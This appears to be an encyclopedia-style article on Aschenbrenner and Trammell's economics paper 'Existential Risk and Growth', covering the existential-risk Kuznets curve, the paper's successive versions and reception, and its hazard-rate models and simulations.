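# Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Existential Risk and Growth" and the existential-risk Kuznets curve

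## The paper, its question, and the people who took it up

"Existential Risk and Growth" is an economics paper about whether economic growth makes humanity more or less likely to destroy itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote the first draft in 2019, while he was a teenage undergraduate at Columbia University, and later rebuilt the argument with the economist Philip Trammell. The paper's main idea is the existential risk Kuznets curve. As a society grows richer, its yearly risk of a civilization-ending catastrophe first rises, because growth brings dangerous technologies, and later falls, because richer people will give up more consumption to stay safe. If that is right, faster growth can improve humanity's chance of surviving.

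Many people who worry about human survival have drawn the opposite lesson and want growth to slow down. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) trace that view back to the Club of Rome's 1972 report on the limits to growth, and see it again in recent calls to pause the development of artificial intelligence (AI). The worry is understandable, because the research that made people rich also produced nuclear weapons and the means to engineer new pathogens. But Aschenbrenner argues in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)* that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety." He reasons that a society that stops growing today keeps the weapons it has, and over enough centuries somebody uses them.

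### Measuring the risk

In this literature, an existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, gives the example of a war that permanently returns humanity to the Stone Age. He excludes a slow, irreversible spread of tyranny, because people living under it would still have lives of some value. He also excludes asteroids and other natural dangers. The 2024 version cites an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that natural causes have less than a one in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any given year, which is far lower than most guesses about man-made risk.

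The hazard rate, written δ, is the probability per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Cumulative risk is the area under the hazard rate curve over all future time. The survival probability is the chance that no man-made catastrophe ever happens, and it equals e raised to the power of minus cumulative risk.

A constant risk of catastrophe, however small, makes catastrophe almost certain over a long enough period. At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the cumulative hazard over 1,000 years is 1, so humanity has roughly a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of surviving the millennium. Its chance of surviving 10,000 years is about one in 22,000.

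If the hazard rate instead starts at the same 0.1% but halves every century, cumulative risk over the whole future is about 0.14, and the survival probability is about 87%. So a long future requires risk to fall toward zero, and quickly. A hazard rate of 1/(1,000 + t) after t years would also start at 0.1% and fall toward zero, but too slowly. The chance of survival would be 50% after 1,000 years and 10% after 9,000, and would keep falling toward zero. This is why Aschenbrenner cares so much about the shape of the curve. A brief rise in risk may be worth accepting if it brings forward a lasting fall.

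### The time of perils and the Kuznets curve

The astronomer Carl Sagan and the philosopher Derek Parfit both suggested that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", a period of unusually high existential risk after which the risk falls to a low level. Sagan thought that every technological civilization might reach such a point, and that some would learn restraint while others perished. Parfit expected the danger to shrink within a few centuries, partly because our descendants could spread to other planets.

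Neither of them had a worked-out account of why risk should fall and stay low. The philosopher David Thorstad later complained that the literature as a whole had mostly asserted the time of perils without defending it, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept this criticism.

Aschenbrenner drew his account from environmental economics. In 1955 Simon Kuznets proposed that income inequality rises and then falls as a country develops. In the 1990s economists noticed a similar pattern in some kinds of pollution and named it the environmental Kuznets curve. Nancy Stokey explained in 1998 how it could arise. In her model a society chooses how dirty its production methods are, and dirtier methods yield more output. A poor society uses the dirtiest methods available because it values extra consumption highly, so pollution rises with output. Past a certain income, extra consumption matters less relative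 to clean air, and the society starts giving up some output to use cleaner methods. If the value of extra consumption falls fast enough as people get richer, pollution declines even as the economy grows.

Aschenbrenner notes in the 2019 draft that extinction, unlike smog, can't be reversed. Pollution in Stokey's model makes life somewhat worse while it lasts, and a society that gets rich can clean it up afterward. For extinction, showing that the hazard rate rises and then falls is therefore not enough. The total area under the hazard curve also has to be small enough that humanity is likely to survive the period of high risk.

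Aschenbrenner took the link between wealth and safety from Robert Hall and Charles Jones, who asked in 2007 why rich countries spend a growing share of their income on health. They answered that consumption within any one year has diminishing returns. A third car adds little for someone who already has two, while another year of life gives them more time to enjoy everything they have. So as people grow richer, staying alive becomes more valuable compared with buying more things. Hall and Jones calculated that Americans might sensibly spend more than 30% of their income on health by the middle of this century. Aschenbrenner applied the same reasoning to dangers that threaten everyone at once. People in his model don't need to care about distant generations. Even if they discount the future and mostly want to avoid dying themselves, they buy more protection once they can afford it.

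### From summer project to working paper

The paper has kept its title through several versions, but its models and claims have changed. Aschenbrenner wrote the draft labeled "Version 0.5", dated September 2, 2019, as a summer research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford center that studied large-scale risks. Trammell supervised him. The draft's abstract ends with the warning that a catastrophe may be impossible to avert if risk grows steeply with the size of the economy and research yields less and less.

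The Global Priorities Institute, another Oxford research center, issued the next version of *Existential risk and growth* as Working Paper 6-2020. Aschenbrenner (2020) kept the abstract nearly the same as in 2019 but dropped the warning at the end, so it sounds more hopeful.

Trammell then joined as co-author, and they replaced the original model with simpler and more general ones. The institute issued the result, *Existential Risk and Growth*, as Working Paper 13-2024. Its abstract has two versions. In one, Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) write that "acceleration typically decreases the risk" of a catastrophe ever happening. In the other, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) make the claim only for a "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up every technology together. The second claim is narrower because, in practice, governments and companies can speed up some technologies and hold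 back others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prepared a draft dated December 7, 2024 for the annual meeting of American economists. Their slides (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) give January 3 as the date of the talk, which was part of a session on policy for transformative AI.

Stanford's Digital Economy Lab released the 2025 version on December 23, and the claim changed again. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) now argue that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, society gives up no safety by developing faster. This implies that a society can also develop too fast, which readers of the earlier abstracts could easily have missed.

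### Cowen's backing and the popular essay

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, noticed the draft within weeks. In a September 2019 post there, *Existential risk and growth*, he reprinted the abstract, wrote "Bravo!", praised "44 pp. of brilliant text" and passed on a rumor that the author was about 17. He asked anyone who knew Aschenbrenner to have him get in touch.

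A grant followed in November from Emergent Ventures, Cowen's program for funding promising individuals. Cowen had received special funding for people who study progress, and Marginal Revolution's *Progress Studies tranche of Emergent Ventures* (2019) lists Aschenbrenner among the winners as a "17 year old economics prodigy", with a link to the paper. The grant was for a summer in the Bay Area and his career in general. Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism, all close to the longtermist side, backed the research itself, according to the 2024 version, which also thanks Cowen for comments.

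Saloni Dattani and Sam Bowman won a grant in the same round to set up a website about progress, and later helped found the online magazine Works in Progress. Its second issue, in October 2020, carried Aschenbrenner's popular version of the argument, "Securing Posterity". Cowen quoted it at once in Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020) and called it "very useful". Max Roser, the founder of Our World in Data, recommended the essay the following summer and already called the paper "famous". When the 2025 version appeared, Cowen reprinted its abstract in a second post with the old title, Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth*, and added only "Self-recommending…". He did not examine the model in any of these posts. They brought the paper readers and show that he liked its conclusion, but they are not evidence that it is correct.

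The essay goes further than the paper in several places. A blog post, *Those concerned for posterity should respond with a unified voice* (2020), reprints the essay's closing pages, where Aschenbrenner compares two ways of making people care more about catastrophe. One is to persuade them to value the future more, as longtermists try to do. The other is to make them richer. By his calculation, doubling people's consumption might do about as much as lowering their discount rate from 2% to 1.4%. He even considers whether fighting poverty could be the best way to reduce existential risk.

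He then warns about people who want more caution. In his simulation, faster growth raised risk at first and lowered total risk only after several centuries. An impatient public might therefore prefer slow growth, which protects the living but puts their descendants at greater risk. He grants that people who work on existential risk are not asking for slow growth, but he fears that their ideas will contribute to "ever-more safety bureaucracy". He blames American regulators for a slow response to the coronavirus and concludes, "We choose growth".

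In the model, people become more cautious as they get richer, and their caution saves everyone, but this part of the essay treats a rich country's caution as the problem. Both could be true if wealthy societies buy a lot of the wrong kind of safety. In that case, rising wealth would not be enough, and someone would also have to direct the money to measures that reduce the risk of extinction.

### Early enthusiasm among effective altruists

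Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of its members are longtermists, who hold that protecting the very long-run future is a leading moral priority. Aschenbrenner posted his draft on the movement's forum the day after he finished it, under the username leopold and the title *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (leopold 2019). Max Daniel, who had helped organize the summer fellowship, called it one of the most exciting pieces of research he had seen in years. Trammell, who had supervised the research, agreed. Zach Groff thought it "extremely impressive" as economics. The post won a Forum Prize in 2020, though the forum's Aaron Gertler explained that the judges cared more about structure and clarity than about whether an author's conclusion was right.

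Some of this praise came from people who had contributed to the project, and not every admirer had read the paper closely. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wrote "great paper and exciting work" and added that he had only skimmed it. Commenters in the same thread also raised objections, including that rival nations do not behave like one sensible planner.

Todd praised the paper but also asked whether the world already spends far too little on safety, if most people discount the future and most countries leave the cost of safety to others. If so, he asked, would someone who cares about the long run do much more good by funding safety directly than by promoting growth? Aschenbrenner replied that this "could definitely be the case" and that he did not know which would be more effective. His answer matters for later work that builds on the paper, because even if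 growth reduces existential risk, promoting it might be a poor use of a longtermist's next dollar.

### Between progress studies and longtermism

Progress studies is a movement that studies the causes of scientific, technological and economic progress in order to speed it up. Cowen and Patrick Collison, the co-founder of the payments company Stripe, had proposed it in a magazine article about a month before Aschenbrenner finished his draft. In his 2018 book *Stubborn Attachments*, Cowen had already argued that societies should seek the highest rate of growth they can sustain while respecting human rights. His main reason is that growth compounds. He points out that if the American economy had grown one percentage point a year more slowly between 1870 and 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been no richer than Mexicans. He also holds, as he and Parfit had argued in 1992, that people's welfare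 should not count for less because it lies in the future, so he gives small changes in growth enormous moral weight.

*Stubborn Attachments* treats the survival of civilization mostly as a condition that growth has to meet, while in Aschenbrenner's model growth helps to meet it. This gave progress studies a reason it had lacked for promoting growth, one that longtermists could accept on their own terms. Longtermists usually reply to talk of faster growth that whether humanity reaches the future matters more than how soon. Jackson Wagner made that point in leopold's launch thread in 2022, and thought models like Aschenbrenner's might become a "medium-termist" bridge between causes. He also said he still did not know whether he wanted more growth.

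Longtermists gained an economic argument for the time of perils, and they need such an argument. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that high estimates of risk tend to weaken the case for working on risk. If the chance of catastrophe is 20% in every century, forever, humanity can expect to survive about four more centuries, and even eliminating all of this century's risk would add just one. If the danger passes after this century, the same effort removes a 20% chance of losing a future that might last millions of years. So the astronomical stakes that longtermists describe depend on risk coming down. Thorstad doubts that it will, but according to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, a forum post about his work, he considers the Kuznets curve the best argument that it might.

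Writers from both camps have discussed how compatible the two movements are. Clara Collier opened *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!*, her conversation with Jason Crawford, another of Cowen's 2019 grant winners, by stressing how much the movements share. She said that both come from the same world of "California techies crossed with wonky economists", believe that technology shapes human life, and are interested in steering it. Peter Hartree, commenting on Daniel's forum post *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA*, guessed that the two sides would disagree about how much harm a culture does by fearing technology. On that question, "Securing Posterity" is plainly a progress-studies essay.

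In 2021 Crawford asked on the forum, in *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies*, how people who work on existential risk weigh reducing it against other losses. One of them replied that the field has no agreed answer. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread with Crawford, a longtermist argued that one more person can probably achieve far more by working on existential risk, because the world already spends more than $1 trillion a year on research and development and nearly every government wants growth. Todd made a similar point in 2019, and the Kuznets curve does not refute it.

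Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, raised a different doubt. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), he argues that the standard case for progress depends heavily on how humanity's history ends. If progress brings everything forward by a year, including the end, humanity lives through the same history a year earlier and gains nothing overall. Defenders of progress therefore need an account of how growth affects extinction, and Aschenbrenner's is one of the few written ones. The post *Safe Stasis Fallacy* accepts half of his account, that standing still is dangerous, but leaves open whether the best response is to speed up, favor safer technologies, or shut dangerous work down.

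AI has strained the alliance. In the spring of 2023 Cowen argued for pressing ahead with it because nobody can foresee where such a technology leads. Aschenbrenner (2023), in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, compared advanced AI to the most powerful weapon ever made and rejected both "lockdown forever" and "let 'er rip". By then he had worked for the FTX Future Fund, a charity that collapsed with Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. He soon joined OpenAI, which fired him in April 2024. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay predicting superhuman AI within the decade, and started a hedge fund of the same name. The fund managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025, according to Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into…*.

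Some advocates of growth have nonetheless used the joint paper to argue for developing AI quickly. James Pethokoukis, who wrote *The Conservative Futurist*, summarized the 2024 version in his newsletter, *Faster, please!*, early in 2025. He fairly noted that Jones reaches a more cautious view of AI in other work, but still concluded in "AI acceleration" that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". The 2024 version does not support that conclusion, because its main result concerns technology as a whole. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that backing vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may well reduce the risk from pandemics more than speeding or slowing all research would.

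## The original argument: richer societies pay more for safety

In his 2019 draft, Aschenbrenner modeled an economy with two sectors. The consumption sector makes everything people enjoy, and the safety sector makes whatever lowers the risk of catastrophe, such as pollution controls, arms treaties, and laboratory protections that stop an engineered pathogen from escaping. Each sector employs workers, who produce goods, and scientists, who find ideas that make the workers more productive. Society chooses how many people become scientists and how to split both groups between the two sectors.

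The equations and figures below come from the 2019 draft. In the abstract of the 2020 paper, Aschenbrenner makes the same claims about whether growth raises or lowers risk, but gives no numbers.

### Growth and the hazard rate

Growth in the model comes from ideas, as in earlier work by Jones. A sector's output equals its number of workers multiplied by A^α, where A is its stock of ideas and α measures how much ideas add to output. Scientists add to the stock at the rate S^λ·A^φ, where S is the number of scientists in the sector. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of scientists less than doubles their discoveries. φ measures how much old ideas help scientists find new ones. Aschenbrenner assumes that φ is below 1, so growth eventually slows toward zero unless the number of scientists keeps rising, which requires the population to keep rising.

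With a fixed division of labor, output per person eventually grows at αλ/(1 − φ) times the rate of population growth. This fraction measures the strength of returns to research. It is 1.8 in Aschenbrenner's simulation, so if the population grows by 1% a year, output per person eventually grows by 1.8% a year.

The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ · C^ε · H^(−β)

where C is the world's total consumption, H is its total safety output and δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall level of risk. Suppose ε is 0.4 and β is 0.3, as in the simulation. Doubling consumption alone raises the hazard rate by 32%, and doubling safety output alone lowers it by 19%. Doubling both raises it by 7%. That last figure reflects the scale effect, ε − β, which is positive here, so a bigger economy is a more dangerous one unless it devotes a growing share of its effort to safety.

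Aschenbrenner uses totals rather than per-person amounts because the danger of a nuclear winter, for example, depends on how many warheads exist, not on how many people there are. He also makes risk depend on how much the world produces rather than how fast it invents things. A reader in Aschenbrenner's launch thread doubted this, expecting risk to fall if growth stopped because nobody would be inventing new dangers. Trammell replied that the model simplifies here, but he guessed that most of today's risk comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate. He suggested that if the hazard is now 1% per century, stopping growth might lower it to 0.8%. The claim that stagnation is dangerous depends heavily on that guess.

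### Why wealth buys safety

The model gives each person a yearly welfare of

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ)

where c is that person's consumption and γ is the curvature of utility. Death counts as zero. When γ is above 1, the second term is negative and shrinks toward zero as people get richer, so ū is a ceiling that no amount of consumption can lift them past. This is how the model expresses Hall and Jones's point about diminishing returns.

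The relative value of life is the welfare from a year of life divided by the value of that year's consumption. It equals ū·c^(γ−1) − 1/(γ − 1), which rises with consumption whenever γ is above 1. Aschenbrenner starts with people who consume $20,000 a year and value a year of life at $80,000, or four times as much. If γ is 1.5 and their consumption quadruples to $80,000, the ratio rises to ten, so they value a year of life at $800,000.

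The next step is to see how much labor such people would put into safety. At a pure time preference of 2%, the whole future is worth roughly 50 times the coming year, so the first group values staying alive at about 200 years of consumption. A hazard rate of 0.1% therefore costs them the equivalent of about 20% of a year's consumption every year. Call this cost x. The optimal allocation, meaning the one a single planner with the public's impatience would choose, sets the ratio of safety workers to consumption workers at

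βx/(1 − εx)

The numerator is what safety work gains by reducing risk, and the denominator is the value of consumption minus the danger it creates. When x is 0.2, about 6% of workers should work on safety. The richer group faces the same hazard, but its x is 0.5, so the share rises to about 16%.

The demand for safety rises with income at any positive rate of time preference, though a more patient person would buy more safety at every level of wealth. Aschenbrenner and Trammell kept this link between income and safety when they rebuilt the model in 2024.

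There is also a limit on x. If it reached 1/ε, or 2.5 in this example, another hour of consumption work would do more harm by adding risk than good by adding enjoyment. So as people get richer and the value of life rises, the hazard rate has to fall to keep x below the limit. In the long run it falls exponentially, which is fast enough to keep cumulative risk finite.

### Three possible worlds

Whether this rescues humanity depends on how large the scale effect is.

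| | Fixed share of effort on safety | Optimal allocation, γ of 1 or less | Optimal allocation, γ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε below β | Risk falls to zero; survival possible | Risk falls to zero; survival possible | Risk falls to zero; survival possible |
| ε moderately above β | Risk grows without limit; catastrophe certain | Risk falls too slowly or levels off; catastrophe certain | Risk eventually falls to zero; survival possible |
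| ε far above β | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain |

If ε is below β, safety output lowers risk more than consumption raises it, so growth reduces risk even if nobody becomes more cautious. If ε is moderately above β, growth keeps pushing the hazard rate up in a society that always spends the same share on safety, and catastrophe is eventually certain. With the simulation's values, that society's hazard rate would eventually double about every 250 years. A society that becomes more cautious as it gets richer may survive if γ is above 1. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate still falls toward zero, but so slowly that cumulative risk is infinite.

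If ε is far above β, even the most cautious society fails. Suppose nearly everyone works on safety and consumption per person stops growing. A larger population still means more total activity, which makes the hazard rate grow by (ε − β) times the population growth rate. Better safety technology pulls the other way, by β·αλ/(1 − φ) times the population growth rate. Safety loses this race when

(ε − β)/β > αλ/(1 − φ)

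With ε at 0.4 and β at 0.3, the left side is 1/3. Aschenbrenner takes values of 0.5 to 2 for the right side from Jones and Paul Romer, so catastrophe is avoidable throughout that range. But if returns to research are 0.5, the bottom of the range, raising ε from 0.4 to 0.45 is enough to make catastrophe certain.

Stopping population growth would not help in this model, because progress in safety would stop too, leaving the hazard rate unchanged. Shrinking consumption could hold risk down, but only by making life so miserable that people would prefer extinction. This conclusion may depend heavily on how the model ties ideas to population. In *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, part of a review written with Alex Holness-Tofts, Ben Snodin reported that Trammell had a fixed-population version in which doom was no longer certain if γ was high enough.

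### Thin evidence for the parameters

Aschenbrenner calls his evidence on the parameters "sparse". He has the most support for γ, which studies of asset prices and labor supply mostly put above 1, as the argument requires. For pure time preference, he cites the 1.5% a year that William Nordhaus uses in his climate model, and financial data that suggest 2% to 5%.

The scale effect matters more, but Aschenbrenner knows much less about it. He reasons that world output and man-made risk have both grown enormously over the past century, while the share of output spent on safety has probably not fallen. If the hazard equation is right, this implies that ε is greater than β. But he found no good data on safety spending, and his evidence that risk has risen is largely that new dangers have appeared and that the scientists who set the Doomsday Clock judge it to have risen.

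The same reasoning could lead to too strong a conclusion. Aschenbrenner says that the world spent almost nothing on preventing existential catastrophe a century or two ago, so safety output must have grown far faster than consumption. If, for illustration, consumption grew 30-fold and safety output 1,000-fold, and risk still rose, ε would have to be more than twice β, and (ε − β)/β would be above 1. That is well above the 1/3 in his simulation, and it would mean certain catastrophe if returns to research are in the lower part of the range. He leans toward that part of the range because Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found sharply diminishing returns to research in many industries.

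Aschenbrenner accepts that the hopeless case is "surprisingly possible", but he sets it aside, partly because he thinks the moderate case is more likely and partly because nothing anyone does in the hopeless case can change the chance of surviving forever. The second reason is practical advice about where to direct effort and does not make the moderate case more likely.

Todd questioned that advice in Aschenbrenner's thread. He wrote that even if catastrophe is certain eventually, humanity might expect to survive for tens of millions of years first, and extending that time could be very valuable. Aschenbrenner replied that worlds where humanity survives for a very long time are worth dramatically more, but that he wanted to think further about such cases. He added that if the economy might someday start growing in a different way, the goal could be to maximize humanity's chance of surviving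 until then.

### The simulated curve

Aschenbrenner simulated the optimal allocation to see how risk might change between now and the distant future. He set γ to 1.5, ρ to 2%, and population growth to 1% a year. He chose the remaining values so that the year representing today would roughly resemble the present, with consumption per person growing by 1% a year, about 95% of workers in the consumption sector, and a hazard rate of 0.1% a year. He says this is an illustration, not a formal calibration, and that other reasonable values give the same general shape.

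In Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard rate rises for centuries before today and for a long time afterward. Workers move into safety first, and scientists follow later. Eventually safety output grows fast enough to outweigh the scale effect, and the hazard rate starts to fall, though it ends up halving only about every 280 years. The share of people producing consumption goods shrinks toward zero, but consumption per person never stops growing, because the population grows fast enough that the number of scientists improving those goods still rises.

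Humanity's chance of surviving from today onward comes to 19.3%, which corresponds to a cumulative risk of about 1.65. This chance depends on the assumed hazard of 0.1% today. If the hazard were a tenth as high at every point in time, the chance of survival would be about 85%.

Aschenbrenner then let the population grow by 2% a year for 30 years around the present, as a stand-in for anything that permanently enlarges the economy. The hazard rate rises faster at first, but people also become richer sooner, so they shift resources to safety sooner and the hazard rate starts falling earlier. The probability of survival rises from 19.3% to 20.8%, and cumulative risk falls from about 1.65 to 1.57, a reduction equal to about 75 years of risk at today's hazard rate.

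The benefit of faster growth takes centuries to appear. A reader in leopold's thread pointed out that faster growth seems to raise the risk over the next hundred years, and asked why the graphs covered so many centuries. Another reader replied that with different parameter values the risk could rise and fall within decades, but agreed that if something decisive happens within 50 to 100 years, the benefit may never arrive.

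In another simulation, a temporary boom lowers the chance of survival by about 0.17 percentage points. Population grows by 2% a year for 40 years, then stays flat for the next 40, which returns it to its original path. The boom adds risk while it lasts but leaves people no richer afterward, so they don't buy safety any earlier. Aschenbrenner finds this effect surprisingly large for something like a business cycle, but the comparison is loose, since at its peak his boom puts the population nearly 50% above its original path.

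By contrast, a slump followed by a full recovery slightly improves the odds. This qualifies the warning in both abstracts that "even short-term stagnation could substantially curtail the future of humanity", because stagnation does that in the model only if the economy never catches up. The draft contains a few minor errors, according to *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, and Snodin thought that correcting them might change some conclusions, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

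Aschenbrenner warns that the curve can hardly be tested, because the hump lasts hundreds or even thousands of years. Anyone who examined only the few centuries around the present would probably see only rising risk. He also warns that the optimal allocation is not a forecast. The world probably spends less on safety than the planner would, because countries can leave the cost to others.

Aschenbrenner still thinks the optimum is worth studying, because institutions may move toward it over the centuries and because it is the best that even perfect institutions could do for an impatient public. He calls it the "democratic possibilities frontier". The rising risk of the past century therefore need not mean that markets or governments have failed, since an impatient public might have chosen it. But if real societies stay well short of the frontier, the simulation is little help in predicting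 whether their risk will eventually fall.

### Growth or patience

The draft also contains the calculation behind the popular essay's comparison of wealth with patience. Once people are fairly well off and the hazard rate is low, halving ρ roughly doubles their concern for safety, while doubling their consumption multiplies that concern by 2^(γ−1). If γ is 2, doubling consumption therefore has the same effect as cutting ρ from 2% to 1%. If γ is 1.5, it matches a cut from 2% to 1.41%, which is the source of the figure that *Those concerned for posterity should respond with a unified voice* reprints from the essay. The equivalent cut is to 1.87% if γ is 1.1, and to 0.25% if γ is 4. For poorer people, extra income raises concern for safety more than these figures suggest.

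This comparison leaves out how hard each change would be to bring about. Snodin, in *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, thought that lowering discount rates was probably the easier way to reduce existential risk, depending on γ. Arithmetic supports this view, since a policy that raised growth from 1% to 1.1% a year would take almost 700 years to make people twice as rich as they would otherwise have been. But nobody has shown how to halve a whole society's impatience, and persuading a few philanthropists or officials is a much smaller change than the one in the model.

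Aschenbrenner's best argument for growth is that its effects last. In his thread, he pointed out that even one year of slightly faster growth leaves people richer, and so willing to spend more on safety, from then on, whereas money spent directly on safety may buy only temporary protection. He allowed that safety research could also have lasting effects. The draft does not calculate whether growth or direct safety spending would save more lives per dollar, and he lists this as a question for future work.

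## The revised argument: faster technology shortens the dangerous period

In the original model, catastrophe becomes more likely when the world consumes more. David Thorstad objected in *High risk, low reward*, a paper for *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, that the dangers that worry people most come from technology rather than consumption. This matters because people in the model make themselves safer by consuming less. A group that releases an engineered pathogen might use a tiny share of world output, and the attack would be no less likely if everyone else stopped buying cars.

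In the next part of the review, *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, Snodin partly defends the first model. Snodin argues that ideas do no damage until somebody uses them, so a civilization could safely know how to build nuclear weapons if it never built any. On this view, production is a reasonable proxy for danger, though Snodin doubts that a nuclear weapon is much like a consumption good.

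Trammell and Aschenbrenner changed the model anyway. In the 2024 version, the hazard rate depends on technology, and they write in a footnote that they think the new model is "robust to this criticism". They begin with a world that has no safety policy.

### Less time at each level

Let A stand for the level of technology, and suppose that each level carries its own hazard rate, δ(A). A level might include the ability to engineer pathogens and also the ability to detect new diseases and make vaccines, so the hazard can rise or fall as technology advances. If technology keeps advancing, society passes through each level once. Cumulative risk is then the hazard at each level times the time spent there, added up over all levels:

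cumulative risk = ∫ δ(A) · (1/Ȧ) dA

Here Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances, so 1/Ȧ is the time each unit of progress takes. Faster progress leaves the hazard at each level of technology unchanged but shortens the time spent there. Suppose a stretch of development carries a hazard of 0.2% a year. Humanity's chance of getting through it is about 82% if the crossing takes 100 years and about 90% if it takes 50.

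This is true even if the next levels of technology are more dangerous than the present one. People living through a burst of progress would see the hazard rise and might conclude that progress was hurting humanity's chances of survival, when they were only facing the same dangers earlier and getting past them sooner. In their 2025 slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this the "illusion of risky growth".

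If the hazard never falls toward zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed. But speed can determine whether the hazard falls fast enough. Suppose the hazard is inversely proportional to the level of technology. If technology advances by the same amount every year, the hazard falls roughly like 1/t, which is too slow for survival. If technology grows by the same percentage every year, the hazard falls exponentially and humanity has a chance of surviving.

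Under permanent stagnation, the hazard stays at its current level, so catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the century repeated enough times, humanity would presumably fail to survive it.

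They admit two weaknesses in this argument. It gives no reason to expect the hazard will ever fall, so anyone who thinks technology has raised risk so far would be speeding up its development "on the blind hope" that the trend reverses. The argument also applies only if everything that affects risk speeds up together.

Their counterexample shows that faster growth can otherwise make catastrophe certain. The hazard is A·x, where A is the level of technology and x is the share of the danger that gets past society's safeguards. The safeguards improve on a fixed schedule, x = 1/(1 + t)², however fast technology grows. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the hazard falls as 1/(1 + t)^1.5, cumulative risk is 2, and the survival probability is about 14%. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5 instead, the hazard falls only as 1/(1 + t)^0.5, cumulative risk is infinite, and the survival probability is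 zero.

Treaties and regulators may well follow this kind of timetable. There is also reason to expect dangerous technology to advance faster than defenses. In the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh argues that companies profit from building dangerous capabilities but have weaker reasons to build defenses, because rivals and future generations share the benefits. If he is right, faster innovation may in practice resemble the counterexample more than the balanced speedup.

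### A planner who gives up consumption

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's next step is to let society choose x. Technology A now also measures how much society could consume, and x is the fraction it actually consumes, so consumption is C = A·x. Society gives up the rest for safety, by banning risky production methods or paying for services such as pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ · A^a · x^b

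The 2024 version uses α and β instead of a and b, but α and β mean something else in the 2019 draft. Because a is positive, better technology raises the hazard if x stays the same. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that b is greater than 1, which gives safety efforts diminishing returns, and that b is greater than a.

A planner now chooses x at every moment. Giving up another 1% of consumption costs about 1% of C^(1−γ) in welfare. It also lowers the hazard by about b%, which is worth b% of δ·v, where v is the expected discounted value of the future. A planner who is making some sacrifice therefore keeps the two sides equal:

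C^(1−γ) = b · δ · v

In a poor society the left side is larger even when x = 1, so the planner gives up nothing. The hazard is then δ̄·A^a, and it rises a times as fast as technology. As technology advances, the right side grows. If γ is above 1, the left side also shrinks, so the two sides eventually meet and the planner starts making sacrifices. From then on,

δ = C^(1−γ) / (b · v)

When γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good life can get, and therefore to v. Once v is near its limit, the hazard is roughly proportional to C^(1−γ), so it falls toward zero as consumption grows.

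The speed of the fall comes from writing x as C/A, which turns the hazard equation into δ = δ̄·A^(a−b)·C^b. Combining this with the planner's condition shows that if technology grows at rate g, consumption eventually grows at g(b − a)/(b + γ − 1), and the hazard falls at

g · (b − a)(γ − 1)/(b + γ − 1)

This matches the result Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove. With a = 1, b = 2, γ = 2 and technology growth of 2% a year, the hazard at first rises by 2% a year, doubling every 35 years. Later it falls by about 0.7% a year, halving roughly every century.

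That fall requires a large sacrifice. In this example x eventually shrinks by 1.3% a year, so within about a century of the peak society would be giving up around three-quarters of what it could consume. People would still grow richer by about 0.7% a year, because technology would improve faster than x shrank. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore stress that their argument is not a case against regulation, since growth in their model lowers risk largely by bringing severe regulation sooner. They mention Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" as a possible example of the view that x should never fall far below one, and write that nothing in their paper supports that view.

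If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls too slowly for humanity to survive. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level, and faster growth can shorten humanity's life expectancy by making a poor, fairly safe society richer and permanently more dangerous sooner.

With γ above 1, even the expectation of growth lowers risk, because it makes the future more valuable. Once the planner has begun making sacrifices, people therefore protect themselves more before the extra wealth arrives. Slow growth may not be enough for humanity to survive. With the example's values, technology that grows only as a power of time has to grow faster than t³ to give humanity any chance, so a permanent switch to linear progress would be fatal.

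Trammell and Aschenbrenner's own simulation sets γ to 1.5 and keeps the other values from the example. They start it in 1949, because that is when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and set today's hazard at 0.1% a year. Risk peaks about 25 years from now, and the survival probability is about 65%, compared with 19.3% in the 2019 draft. They chose several of the values so that the hazard would peak soon and the curve would be easy to see, so the improvement doesn't reflect new evidence about the world.

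Most of the danger in this simulation comes after the peak, because the hazard later takes around 170 years to halve. The 25 years before the peak add about 0.03 to cumulative risk, out of a total of about 0.43. A sudden jump in technology equal to ten years of progress raises the survival probability by about 0.7 percentage points.

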